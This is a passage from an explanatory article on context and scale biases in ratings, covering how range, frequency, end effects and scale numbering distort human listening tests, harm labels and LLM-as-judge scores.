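Some fall was likely even without a context effect. Cooper and Yamagishi selected systems for their high original scores, which were partly luck, so the average would tend to drop on a second measurement (regression to the mean). This effect should be small, because each original average came from 304 people who each rated one recording. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of an average is 1/√304, or about 0.06. The luckiest of 187 systems would then be overrated by roughly 0.15 points, far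 less than the largest falls.

The change of listeners is harder to rule out as an explanation. The new listeners never rated the full set of 187, so every comparison with the original test also compares two groups of people. If the new group had just been stricter, all the scores would have dropped, which did not happen. But listeners who were better at hearing flaws in English speech would have marked down only the flawed voices, which would look just like a range effect.

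Comparing the new tests with each other avoids this problem and removes any effect of luck in the original scores. System G scored 0.39 points lower among 11 systems than among 23. However, it was already the worst synthetic voice among the 23, so its rank and its position in the range could barely fall. Perhaps the 12 discarded systems had some recordings worse than G's. The difference could also reflect the tastes of the 24 people in the last test.

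More data could be one of several causes of the rise from 2 to 25 significant differences. In the new tests, the count rose from 11 to 17 to 25 as the number of ratings per system rose from 128 to 256 to 384, and it stopped rising when the number of ratings did. But more data could not explain why the original test found only 2 differences with 304 ratings per system when the 93-system test found 11 with 128.

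The statistical correction might explain some of that gap. Cooper and Yamagishi used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when more pairs are compared, but they don't state how many pairs they counted. There are 17,391 pairs among 187 systems and 55 among 11. If they counted every pair in each test, the threshold for significance was far stricter in the original test. The results of the last listening test may also be less precise than they appear, because the Mann-Whitney significance test assumes that ratings are independent and each listener rated 16 recordings per system.

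The new 1s and the falls of about a point are therefore too large to be regression to the mean, and their direction and pattern match what context effects predict. Their exact size is uncertain because the listeners changed. A narrow test also plausibly reveals more differences between good systems, but the jump from 2 to 25 significantly different pairs does not measure how much the narrower range contributed. There is no evidence that context reversed an established order. The two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order, and the systems that swapped places had not differed significantly before.

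### Older voices beside newer ones

A system's score can also fall when it is rated alongside better systems. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study in which listeners rated three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge together with four modern neural systems. Each older system's score fell by a full point, but their ranking stayed the same. A significant difference between two of them disappeared, as the range principle predicts when listeners use the same scale for a wider range of quality.

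This result complements the tests on the 187 systems. The researchers chose the three older systems to represent the 2013 challenge, not for their high scores, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain why all three scores fell. But listeners in the new test had years more experience with synthetic voices, and might have rated the older systems lower even without hearing the modern ones in the same session.

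In the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, two baseline systems scored so low that they "somewhat" compressed the scale for the best entries, according to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023). The organisers therefore gave the best three or four systems a second test. *MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that Microsoft's entry averaged 4.3 in the first test and the human recording 4.4, a gap of 2.5% of the scale. In the second test, they scored 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 19%. Removing the weak systems probably helped widen the gap, but so did the new method, which let listeners compare the versions directly and made small flaws easier to hear.

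Published scores of a single system over the years are weaker evidence. Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google, had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper. Other researchers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that stronger competitors may have lowered its score, which would make these tests an unintended version of their own experiment. But they point out that the tests also differed in listeners, sentences, training data, configuration, vocoder (the component that produces the final sound) and the steps of the rating scale. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the versions that other researchers retrained may have sounded worse than the original.

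### The mix of samples in MUSHRA tests

The second test in the 2023 challenge was a MUSHRA test, in which the listener hears several versions of one excerpt and can switch between them. The listener rates each version on its own slider from 0 to 100, with the labels "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" along the scale. The listener can also play the undamaged original as a reference. The versions include a hidden copy of the original, which should score 100, and hidden anchors, which have a standard defect. The low anchor lacks frequencies above 3.5 kHz, which makes it sound muffled, and the middle anchor lacks those above 7 kHz.

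Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, tested whether scores between a fixed top and a fixed bottom are stable. He filtered a 20-second piece of jazz-rock at different frequencies and made two sets of 11 versions. Both sets contained the original, the two anchors and three other shared versions. The remaining five were fairly good in one set and fairly poor in the other. Sixty people rated each set.

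The middle anchor scored 27.3 points higher among the poor versions than among the good ones. The range was the same in both sets, so this is a frequency effect. The difference is close to the 25 points that range-frequency theory predicts when range and frequency have equal weight, given that the middle anchor ranked third from the bottom in the good set and eighth in the poor set. The theory predicts no shift at the ends of the range, and the observed differences did shrink towards both ends. Zieliński did not fit the theory to his data, so the agreement does not come from adjusting the weights.

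One flaw in the comparison is that Zieliński excluded 16 of the 60 listeners who heard the good set but only 5 of the 60 who heard the poor one. Most of the 16 had failed to identify the original or had given the next-best version the same perfect score, a mistake that is easier to make when many versions are good. The remaining listeners may have been better at hearing differences in one group than in the other, though this is unlikely to account for a shift of 27 points.

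Zieliński had suspected that the row of sliders caused the bias, because listeners might rank the versions roughly by eye and then leave the sliders evenly spaced. He gave half of the participants a single slider instead, which showed one version at a time. If anything, the bias grew slightly, by 3.6 points.

In two earlier MUSHRA experiments with experienced listeners, changing the mix of versions shifted scores by up to 22% and 17% of the scale. Zieliński tentatively concludes that experience offers some protection, but this conclusion rests on a comparison between separate studies. The first experiment also varied the range, which shifted scores by up to 13%. In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski had over 120 untrained listeners rate highly skewed sets on scales with and without verbal labels. The skew distorted the scores more than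 the labels did.

A sample's role in the test can also affect its score, so an anchor isn't a fixed reference point just because the recording is always the same. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group of listeners rated filtered sounds much lower when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other filtered sounds. The suggested reason is that this group's training had mentioned "anchors", which may have led the listeners to expect bad quality.

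MUSHRA scores can still be consistent when the tests have a similar context. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) compared three rating methods on three versions of a speech codec (software that compresses speech for transmission) that clearly differed in quality. Listeners heard the expected range of quality during training. All three methods gave the same ranking, and average scores from the two MUSHRA-style methods differed by at most 3.4 points out of 100.

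These experiments used filtered music and compressed speech, not AI output. They are still relevant to synthetic voices, because speech researchers evaluate those with the same method and there is no obvious reason listeners would ignore the mix of samples when a neural network causes the flaws. Zieliński reviewed 15 years of data on such biases and concluded that the methods are "inherently relative". He advises against reading a score as the verbal label next to it. A score of 70 would then show only that a system did fairly well in that particular test, even if the label next to it is "good".

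### When the target becomes rare

Many evaluations ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an output is harmful, instead of a number. This amounts to a scale with two categories and one cut-off. Under the frequency principle, the rater tends to put half of the items in each category. If harmful outputs become rare, the cut-off should therefore move towards the harmless end, so that the rater labels as harmful some outputs they used to accept.

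Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found in several tasks that people expanded a category when examples of it became rarer. In the first task, students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The effect also occurred with threatening faces, and it reversed when blue dots became more common.

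Students widened their idea of blue even after being told that blue dots would become less common. In another version of the experiment, the researchers asked students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a chance to win $10 for being consistent. The shift was smaller among those offered the prize, but it did not disappear.

In the experiment closest to harm labelling, Levari and colleagues wrote short proposals for psychology experiments, averaging about 25 words, and had several hundred people online rate from 1 to 7 whether each study should go ahead. From these ratings they selected 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical proposals. One of the ambiguous studies would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. Then 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals each. The share of unethical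 proposals stayed at a third for half of the students and fell to about 4% for the others, who became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start.

Later work supports the link to range-frequency theory. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Levari made the rare category both rarer and more extreme. Ambiguous items then kept about the same relative position, and the effect shrank or vanished. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (Mühlbauer, 2025) replicated the colour result in two experiments. Range-frequency theory and a rival account, criterion-setting theory, both predicted the size and time course of the shift, so the result does not favour either. In a separate task without category judgments, the mix of colours also altered how similar people found them. Context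 may therefore have changed the impressions themselves, unlike in Mellers and Birnbaum's experiments with dot patterns and exam scores.

The effect is not universal. In studies that Albrecht and Spektor cite, people widened their idea of an overweight body when judging women but not men. Ammalainen and Eppinger (2026) say in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect at all.

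### Feedback can reverse the effect

Research on airport security and medical images had long found the opposite. When weapons or tumours are rare, people miss a larger share of them and are less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback can explain the difference. Participants judged blue and purple dots in two parts, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In each part, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback and fewer when they did.

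Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, a person can notice only that she is saying "blue" less often, and may compensate. With feedback, she also learns about her mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of those mistakes are false alarms, so she becomes more cautious about saying "blue". In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback stayed cautious after it stopped, and their category did not widen.

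The evidence that low prevalence makes people more cautious when they get feedback is stronger than the evidence that it makes them widen their categories when they don't. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested a large group of online volunteers on images of skin lesions. Low prevalence made them more cautious when they had feedback. Without feedback, they shifted slightly the other way, but the shift was not statistically significant.

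Combining several people's answers does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), both individual annotators and crowds missed more targets as targets became rarer. Crowds usually made fewer errors than individuals, but not when individuals missed more than half of the targets. This follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. If seven annotators each have an independent 55% chance of missing a target, the majority will miss it 61% of the time, compared with 29% if each has a 40% chance.

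### What this would mean for harm labelling

Suppose a company asks people to label 1,000 outputs from an old model and 1,000 from a safer new one. The old model's outputs include 300 that are clearly harmful and the new model's include 40. Each set also has 300 borderline outputs. The labellers flag every clearly harmful output and, at first, 20% of the borderline ones.

| | Clearly harmful | Share of borderline outputs flagged | Total flagged |
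|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 20% | 360 |
| New model, same standard | 40 | 20% | 100 |
| New model, wider standard | 40 | 40% | 160 |
| New model, narrower standard | 40 | 10% | 70 |

If the labellers' standard stays constant, the flagged share falls from 36% to 10%. If they widen their idea of harm, it falls only to 16%, and the company underestimates its progress. If they become more cautious about flagging answers, it falls to 7%, and the company overestimates its progress. The labels may also go into training data. A filter trained on them would block more borderline answers under the wider standard and fewer under the narrower one.

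The direction in which the labellers drift may depend on whether the company gives them feedback. Those who label thousands of outputs without learning whether they were right resemble Levari's students, while those who regularly see the correct answers to test items resemble Lyu's participants with feedback, although occasional test items might have a weaker effect than feedback after every answer. On a numeric harm scale, range-frequency theory predicts that borderline outputs will get higher harm ratings as severe ones become rare.

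But there is little direct evidence for text. The ethics experiment is a controlled test with written material, but people wrote the proposals, none was longer than 37 words, and the participants gave no numeric ratings. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, notes that new human judgments of better models differ significantly from older annotations. Annotators may have adjusted to better text, but the difference could also come from the texts, the annotators or the instructions. Missing documentation makes such causes hard to check. The survey cites two reviews in which only 35% and 16% of papers included the questions raters were asked.

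The evidence for range and frequency effects in ratings of chatbot answers and generated images is therefore largely extrapolated from studies of speech, filtered music, coloured dots and short proposals. The direction of the effect has been consistent enough across these materials that it is reasonable to expect it when people rate without feedback, but its size is unknown. It might be smaller for harm ratings made with a detailed rubric than for listeners' ratings of naturalness. But other answers might influence a rating more than other voices do, because annotators may have less settled views about what makes an answer a 4 out of 5 than about how a human voice sounds.

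## Distortions at the ends and the middle of the scale

Range and frequency effects can move a rating anywhere on the scale. Other distortions arise because every scale has a highest and a lowest number. Researchers often group these distortions under "end effects" or "central tendency", although they have different causes and can shift ratings in opposite directions.

| Distortion | What happens | Proposed causes | Pattern in the data |
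|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent judgment at the ends | Raters place the worst and best items more reliably than those in between | Errors can go only one way; the extreme items serve as reference points | Repeated ratings of an item vary less near the ends |
| Avoidance of extreme categories | Raters use the end numbers less often than the items warrant | Saving a number for a later item; uncertainty | The worst items get too high a rating and the best too low a one |
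| Overuse of extreme categories | Raters use the end numbers more often than the items warrant | All-or-nothing judgment; a lenient or severe standard | Items that fit lower or higher categories pile up at an end |
| Ceiling or floor | The items differ in quality beyond the last step of the scale | An end category that covers too much | Ratings pile up at an end, but direct comparison still finds differences |

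Overuse of the top mark and a ceiling effect look the same on a chart of the ratings. It is a ceiling effect if the outputs meet the scale's own description of the top mark. Even a perfect rater would then produce ties, because the scale has no higher mark for the better outputs.

### More consistent judgments at the ends

Psychologists studied the first of these distortions with absolute identification, a task in which people hear or see one item at a time from a known set, such as ten tones, and name its position in the set. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews decades of such experiments. People are most accurate for items at the two ends of the set and less accurate in the middle, a pattern called the bow effect. The effect remains after long practice, and spreading the tones further apart hardly helps. People can tell two neighbouring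 tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two, but often misidentify them in the middle of a larger set.

Part of the bow arises because items at the ends of the scale can be misjudged in only one direction. Suppose a rater gets 70% of items right, rates 15% one step too high and 15% one step too low. The best item has no higher category, so the ratings that would have been too high become correct, and accuracy rises to 85%. Stewart and colleagues report that correcting for this asymmetry greatly reduces the bow. Braida, Lim and colleagues (1984) suggested a further cause in *Intensity perception. XIII. Perceptual anchor model of context-coding*. In their model, listeners locate a sound by its distance from internal reference points at the edges of the range, and this measurement is less precise for sounds far from both.

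In Stewart and colleagues' experiment, people avoided the extreme answers but were still most accurate on the extreme tones. So raters who agree closely on the best output may still be reluctant to give it top marks.

In the example, the rater's remaining errors on the best item all go downwards, so the item's average rating is 0.15 points too low. Even a rater with no reluctance to use the top number can therefore appear to underrate the best items.

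### The pull towards the middle

Central tendency got its name around 1910 from experiments in which students looked at a square of card and then tried to pick the same size from a display on the wall. On average, they chose too small a match for a 7-centimetre square when it was the largest in its series, and too large a match when it was the smallest. Their judgments shifted towards the centre of the stimulus range. They weren't avoiding extreme numbers, because there was no rating scale. In research on ratings, "central tendency" more often means a preference for the middle of the response range.

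Mullally (1967), in *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency*, proposed a statistical explanation, which is that central tendency is regression towards the mean. Draw the line that best predicts a judge's scores from a set of reference scores. Its slope is

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of the judge's scores / standard deviation of the reference scores).

If the judge's ratings and the reference ratings have the same spread but correlate at only 0.5, regressing the judge's ratings on the reference gives a slope of 0.5. On average the judge then overrates weak items and underrates strong ones, even if it gives as many 1s and 5s as the reference. A shallow slope alone therefore doesn't show that a judge avoids extreme categories. Researchers also need to check how often the judge uses them.

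### Saving the top mark

A professor who gives the first student of the day an A has no higher grade left if a much better student comes in next. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that judges avoid extreme categories early in a series to keep them available for later items. In one experiment they describe, judges rated the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of those who expected to rate only that performance, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected to rate eight. None of the judges had seen an earlier performance, so earlier items cannot explain the difference.

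The pattern also appeared when students and professors graded recordings of real oral exams. Good performances never received an A when they came first in a series of six, but 11.5% did when they came fifth. Poor performances received an F 22.4% of the time when they came first and 30.6% when they came fifth. Uncertainty may add to the effect, since people who are unsure tend to avoid extreme judgments, according to research cited in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018). Someone rating the first chatbot answer in a long session has both reasons to avoid giving a 5.

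An LLM judge that grades one item per prompt has no later items to save a 10 for. If it still avoids giving a 10, there must be another cause, perhaps the human ratings it learned from.

### How a ceiling hides progress

Suppose raters give a 4 to answers with a latent quality of 60 to 79 and a 5 to anything from 80 up. Three successive models produce answers of quality 70, 85 and 100, and receive a 4, a 5 and a 5. The two improvements are equally large, but the ratings show only the first. Harm ratings have a similar floor effect. Once nearly every output gets the lowest score, further reductions in harm barely change the ratings.

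Raters might become stricter as answers improve, which the range principle predicts. This would separate the second and third models' scores again, but a 5 would no longer represent the same quality as it did for the first model. Asking raters which of two answers is better avoids the ceiling.

### LLM judges and clock drawings

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested for central tendency with a clinical task. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock showing a certain time, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans, about 100 for each human-assigned score, so an unbiased judge would use all six scores about equally often. They gave the drawings and a description of each score to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude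 4 Sonnet. As a control, they trained image-recognition models on other drawings from the survey.

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the language models, with an average error of 0.67 points (the best image model's was 0.52) and 92% of its scores within one point of the human score. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people scored 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100 drawings. GPT-5's errors had a similar pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

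Any error on a drawing scored 0 or 5 has to be towards the centre, so these errors do not prove central tendency, and the image model is needed as a control. GPT-5 made errors towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings and the best image model on 25.6%, a statistically significant difference. But GPT-5 also made more errors overall. The published accuracy figures imply that it mis-scored roughly 57% of the drawings, against 42% for the image model, so errors towards the centre made up about 60% of each model's errors. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096.

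The individual scores are more informative. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings people had scored 0, and to only 2 of the 100 they had scored 1. It could tell the two groups apart but was too strict about giving a 0, as a judge that avoids an extreme category would be. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings people had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. GPT-5 seems not to have distinguished 4s from 5s in the way the human scorers did, since a judge that was merely strict would still give most of its 5s to the best drawings. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret this result as a scoring tendency, because GPT-5 was clearly able to use the number 5.

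The researchers tried two changes to the prompt:

| GPT-5's prompt | Average error | Correct on drawings scored 0 | Correct on drawings scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples, five per score | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped most at the top, which suggests that GPT-5 had lacked information about what people required for a 5. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical language to test whether it made the model cautious, and the results got worse. They conclude that the bias is intrinsic to current models, and suggest that models acquired people's aversion to extremes through training on human preferences. They did not test that explanation, and two changes to the prompt are too few to rule it out as a cause.

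Compression also appears in the marking of student work. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), language models marked assignments an average of 11.6 points higher than humans did when the human mark was below 50, and 11.9 points lower when it was First-class. When two human marks differed by 10 points, the predicted machine marks differed by 2.5 to 3. Some of this is regression to the mean, because assignments with very low marks include some whose marker was unusually harsh. The spread of the marks is better evidence of compression. The standard deviation of the machine marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. If a third of the variance in human marks were error, a perfect judge would have a ratio of about 0.82, so error could explain the higher ratios, but the lower ones are hard to explain without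 compression.

### Scores crowded near the top

Other judges tend to give high scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Each prompt had one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

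The judges frequently gave both answers the same score. The figures for Llama 3 70B, one of the better judges, show how a longer scale affected this:

| Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale reduced ties by about 15 percentage points, but about 4 of those points were pairs that were then ranked in the wrong order. InternLM2.5 20B gave tied scores to 69% of pairs on the shorter scale.

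The ties show that the printed scores often failed to separate answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Scores between 7 and 9 are not evidence of a ceiling, because the judges could still have given a 10. Nor do the high averages show that the judges were too generous, since many of the answers may have been good.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) provides stronger evidence of overuse. Several judges scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Other judges gave the same solutions lower scores, so the scale's upper limit did not force the Qwen3 scores to the top, although the study calls this a ceiling effect.

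### How both patterns can occur

A judge can compress its scores around any point on the scale. In a simple model, it gives an output that deserves the score *s* a rating of

*r* = *c* + *b*(*s* − *c*),

where *c* is the score it tends towards and *b*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the real difference it preserves. Let *b* be 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. If *c* is 5.5, outputs that deserve a 1 and a 10 receive 3.7 and 7.3, which is central tendency. If *c* is 8.5, outputs that deserve a 6 and a 9 receive 7.5 and 8.7, which is crowding near the top.

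The choice of items also affects which pattern is visible. Zhang and colleagues selected equal numbers of drawings for every score, so a pull towards the middle would show up at both ends. Girrbach and colleagues used chatbot answers, and suggest that judges are generous because most answers seem strong with nothing to compare them with. A set with few terrible answers provides little evidence of how a judge uses the bottom of the scale. The two studies also used different judges, tasks and scales, so comparing them cannot establish which difference matters most.

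The same judge can compress its scores on one task and not on another. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) examines Jev, a model that returns probabilities for permitted answers instead of writing text. When Jev rated humour from 0 to 1, 59% of its scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% of the average human scores. When it rated relevance, its scores were more spread out than the human ones.

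A judge may also avoid only the top of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human raters on essays by English learners. The human ratings were at level 4 or 5 for 36.3% of the judgments, while none of five judges, including Jev, gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. Rounding halfway human averages up inflated the human figure. The researchers list reluctance to award top levels as one possible cause of the gap, along with rules that the human raters knew and the judges did not.

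### The right order but the wrong decision

Compression can leave a ranking intact and still ruin a decision based on a cut-off. Here a judge with *c* = 5 and *b* = 0.4 rates five outputs for harmfulness, and a company blocks anything that scores 7 or more:

| Output | Deserved score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.8 |
| B | 4 | 4.6 |
| C | 6 | 5.4 |
| D | 8 | 6.2 |
| E | 9 | 6.6 |

The judge's scores correlate perfectly with the deserved ones, but the judge blocks nothing when it should block D and E. Lowering the cut-off to 6 solves the problem, if the company has enough outputs with known scores to find that cut-off. If the judge gives only whole numbers, B and C both get a 5, and no cut-off can separate them.

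When a decision depends on a cut-off score, compression matters near the cut-off, not at the ends. In the clock test, a score of 3 or less counts as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 5 as a 4 or a 0 as a 1 doesn't change the result. But Gemini gave a score of 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5. Claude did so for 69% and GPT-5 for 19%.

### Expected scores from token probabilities

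Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of text). Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected score, the same kind of weighted average as in the earlier example of a judge torn between 30 and 40. It breaks ties because two answers with the same most likely score rarely have identical probabilities:

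| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.2 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |

It also removes sampling randomness. When Girrbach and colleagues drew ten scores for each answer, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time.

The researchers compared expected scores with printed scores on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties in the printed scores at random. The main benefit of expected scores was finer ordering. They raised the average share of correctly ordered pairs from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. Correlations with reference ratings of single answers hardly changed, at 0.61 and 0.60 for Llama and 0.59 both times for Phi-4.

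The method depends on the probabilities being informative. With Qwen3 14B, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 74% to 64%. In a task that ranked answers from 22 models, Qwen3 14B's expected scores correlated at −0.15 with a ranking by GPT-5 Mini, while its printed scores correlated at 0.40. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the prompt and produced no usable expected scores.

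Using expected scores does not correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on 7, 8 and 9 for every answer, every expected score will lie roughly between 7 and 9. Girrbach and colleagues note that these scores can be stretched over the whole scale without changing their order, and say that this effectively solves the calibration problem. But stretching does not show which score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Finding that score requires answers whose quality is known from another source.

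Averaging can even add compression, because an expected score of 10 requires complete certainty. A judge that puts 80% probability on 10 and 20% on 8 yields 9.6. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) warns that applying a cut-off to scores that predict an average rating undercounts high ratings. Suppose 40% of people would give each of 100 answers an 8 and the other 60% would give it a 5. Every answer averages 6.2, so none passes a cut-off of 7, although 40% of the individual ratings would.

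## Numbers, labels and direction of the scale

Raters take meaning from a scale's numbers as well as its words, so two scales with the same number of steps and the same end labels can produce different ratings. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) describe a survey in which interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults to rate their success in life on an 11-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to 5 for the others. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose one of the bottom six steps, compared with 13% on the −5 to 5 ladder. When both ladders are scored from 0 to 10, the average answers were 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

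This is probably because the numbers change the meaning of the bottom label. A 0 suggests an absence of success, while −5 suggests failure, so a person with an ordinary career may choose a low step on the ladder that starts at 0 but not on the one that starts at −5. The first ladder looks unipolar (it runs from none of a quality to a lot of it), and the second looks bipolar (it runs from one quality to its opposite).

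Students also gave higher ratings on the scale with negative numbers when they rated their parents' success. The average was 8.1 on that scale and 7.0 on the other, compared with 7.4 and 6.0 when they rated their own. This suggests that the effect isn't just due to people disliking giving themselves a negative number. In another experiment, 22 students read a man's rating of his satisfaction with his health. The rating was always the second-lowest step, which appeared as a 1 on one scale and a −4 on the other. Students who saw the 1 guessed that he had visited a doctor once in the past month, and those who saw the −4 guessed 2.2 times.

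Negative numbers on a scale do not always raise ratings. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) analysed a survey of 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the effects of climate change on scales labelled from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a number below the midpoint on the scale from −5 to 5, compared with 71% on the scale from 0 to 10. Average ratings were lower with negative numbers for all five questions, though the differences were small.

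A zero in the middle may make people decide whether something is good or bad, which would explain both results. People who think their lives have gone fairly well would then choose a positive number, and people who expect climate change to do harm would choose a negative one. A 4 or a 5 out of 10 is less explicit about direction, and people chose the midpoint of the climate scale more often when it was a 5 than when it was a 0. This explanation is untested, and Bottoni and Aizpurua conclude only that the effect may depend on the question.

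### A zero in the middle of a toxicity scale

LLM judges can also misread a scale with a zero in the middle. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, 10 recent reasoning models rated just over 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity. Each model used each of the four response ranges introduced earlier with each of three increasingly detailed prompts, giving 120 judge designs per task. The table shows the averages after conversion to the 1-to-7 scale. Bias is the absolute gap between a judge's average rating and the human average, and error is the average gap per sentence.

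| Response range | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: error | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

On the scale from −3 to 3, LLM judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average and by up to 0.76. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges took 0 to mean "neutral". Toxicity is unipolar, so a harmless sentence should get a −3, but a judge may give it a 0. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the sentence then scores 4 instead of 1. If a tenth of all sentences got a 0 instead of a −3, the average toxicity score would rise by 0.3 points.

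The sentiment results support this explanation. Sentiment has a neutral middle, and the centred scale was no more biased for sentiment ratings than the scale from 1 to 7. Detailed prompts also reduced the bias. The published averages imply that the toxicity bias on the centred scale was about 0.4 points with the shortest prompt and 0.15 with the longest, which describes what each number means.

People rated the sentences only from 1 to 7, so nobody knows how they would have used the centred scale. The German survey suggests that they too might have rated harmless sentences higher than −3. If so, the judges reacted to the numbers as people would, and the problem is more with the scale than with the judges.

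### Favourite digits

Renumbering a scale can affect a judge even without negative numbers. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) numbered the same five-point scale 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families used it to rate the coherence of news summaries from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries with human ratings. Renumbering alone should not change a judge's correlation with the human ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the items. In the rows marked "minus", a smaller model's preference is subtracted, as explained below.

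| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 | 0.344 |
| Llama 8B minus 1B | 0.363 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.408 | 0.375 |
| Llama 8B minus 3B | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.349 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 7B minus 3B | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.352 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 | 0.392 |
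| Qwen 14B minus 3B | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.438 |

The correlation for Qwen 14B alone fell from 0.468 to 0.313 when the scale ran from 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5. The best numbering was 1 to 5 for both Qwen judges but 3 to 7 for Llama 8B.

This is partly because models favour certain digits. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly gave 4s and the smaller Qwen models mostly gave 2s. Llama's 4s could be ordinary central tendency, because 4 is the midpoint of that scale. Qwen's 2s are harder to explain by position, because 2 is the lowest score on this scale but the middle one on the scale from 0 to 4, where the 3B and 7B models also gave it the highest probability. Fujinuma counted unreadable answers as the lowest score, which may have added some 2s on the scale from 2 to 6 but does not affect the probabilities on the scale from 0 to 4.

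### Subtracting a smaller model's preferences

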